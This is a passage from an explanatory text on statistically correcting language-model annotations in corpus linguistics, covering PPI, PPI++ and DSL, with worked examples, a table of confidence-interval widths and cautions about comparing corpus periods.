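Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the estimate by a different route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for averages, regressions and other estimates as well as for shares. For a share, the calculation is simple:

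corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus + (experts' share − model's share in the expert sample)

Suppose the model labels 3.86% of the slots in the whole corpus as examples. In a random sample of 1,000 slots, the experts find 20 examples and the model labels 39. The corrected share is 3.86% + (2.0% − 3.9%), or 1.96%. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

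The gain from these methods depends on how common the construction is. The table shows the approximate half-width of a 95% confidence interval in percentage points, calculated from the standard formulas. It assumes a very large corpus, expert labels for 1,000 randomly chosen examples, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

| Method | True share 2% | True share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | Almost 0, but centred on 3.86% | Almost 0, but centred on 29.9% |
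| The 1,000 expert labels alone | ±0.87 | ±2.84 |
| Inverted formula | ±0.95 | ±1.11 |
| PPI | ±0.88 | ±1.06 |
| PPI++ | ±0.64 | ±1.04 |

For the common construction, every correction makes the interval less than half as wide as the expert labels alone would. For the rare one, the inverted formula does slightly worse than ignoring the model, because it subtracts a false-positive rate as large as the share itself, and 1,000 labels are too few to measure that rate precisely enough. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for the correction to beat a purely human count. When they compared seven models with people's preferences between chatbot answers, none was accurate enough to meet it.

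### Correcting a regression

Linguists often want to estimate more than the share of texts with a given label. They may want to know whether a speaker's age still affects the choice of a construction after controlling for genre, which requires a regression. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), produces a corrected value for every text, and the regression uses that value in place of the model's label.

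First, experts label a random sample. A statistical program then learns to predict the expert's label from the model's label and from other information about the text, and each text receives a prediction from a version of the program that never saw that text's expert label. The corrected value is

corrected value = prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / probability of selection

The second part applies only to texts in the expert sample. For the others, the corrected value is the prediction. Suppose experts label one text in 100, and the program predicts 0.9 for a text they label 0. The corrected value is 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) / 0.01, or −89.1. That value makes no sense as a label, but the text represents 99 others that nobody checked, and on average the corrections cancel the program's errors.

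DSL makes no assumption about how frequent or uneven the model's errors are. It does require that the expert labels be correct and that every text had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for expert labelling. The researcher also needs the whole corpus from the start. This form of DSL works only when the label is what the study tries to explain, such as the choice of construction, rather than an explanatory variable.

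Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the language model was 78% accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from its raw labels was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, DSL removed this bias. Its typical error was 4.3 points, a modest improvement on the 5.0 points from the expert labels alone, so most of its accuracy came from the expert labels.

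Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared DSL with PPI in regressions on four datasets. Both usually came closer to the right answer than the same number of expert labels alone. DSL was better on average, but on one dataset it was worse than both PPI and the expert labels, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

Correcting for errors in the model's labels gives a wider confidence interval than the raw labels would, so a study will miss more real effects. A study of LLM hacking measured this trade-off. Without correction, between 30% and 38% of the tests with no real difference were significant, even when researchers mixed some human labels in with the model's. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But correction also raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by as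 much as 60 percentage points. On average, the most reliable approach was to use 1,000 human labels and no model, which lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%.

Before annotating anything, a linguist can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate how many expert labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. According to the paper, researchers who count a model's labels as expert labels will overestimate what their study can detect.

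No correction can repair a fault in the expert labels. If the experts accept a memory shortcut, it will remain in the corrected estimate. The methods also correct totals and regressions, not individual labels, so they can show that about half the reported examples of a construction are false without identifying which ones.

### Comparing two periods

The inverted formula works only if the model's error rates in the expert sample also hold for the texts being corrected. For example, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology exam questions. The graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, so a correction that assumed the same error rates for both could confidently rank the weaker model first.

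The same thing can happen with two periods of a corpus. In the example where usage stays at 2% but specificity falls from 98% to 96%, the measured share rises from 3.86% to 5.82%. If the linguist measured specificity only in the first period and used it to correct both figures, the corrected shares would be 2.0% and 4.1%, so the correction would increase the false rise from 51% to about 100%. Pooling the two periods and using their average specificity of 97% would be worse still, giving corrected shares of 0.9% and 3.1%.

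The linguist therefore has to estimate the error rates separately for each period, which takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 98% to 96%, experts would have to check roughly 1,100 non-examples from each period. Finding no significant difference in a smaller sample is weak evidence that specificity stayed the same.

DSL doesn't need equal error rates, so it suits such comparisons better, provided the expert sample covers both periods well. PPI can also handle these comparisons if the linguist corrects each period with its own sample.

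### When wrong labels do little harm

A model that makes many errors can still be useful, most clearly when it searches for candidates that a person then reads. In the example with 100,000 slots, a linguist would read the 3,860 the model picked out, reject the 1,960 false ones and keep 1,900 true examples. That is under 4% of the reading a full manual search would take. After this check, a true rise from 2% to 4% would appear as a rise from 1.9% to 3.8%, which is still a doubling.

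This works for comparisons only if the model misses the same proportion of examples in each period. If it found 80% of the examples in the first period and 95% in the second, a construction with a constant share of 2% would seem to rise from 1.6% to 1.9%, and reading the candidates wouldn't reveal the cause. Missed examples hardly matter when the aim is only to show that a construction exists in some variety, because a few examples checked by a linguist are enough.

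Errors also do little harm when they can't affect the comparison. A model that confuses singular and plural nouns won't distort a study that counts them together. If experts check a sample from each group and find similar error rates, a large difference between groups will still show, though it may look somewhat smaller than it is. A finding of no difference is less reliable, because the same kind of errors can make a small real difference too small to detect.
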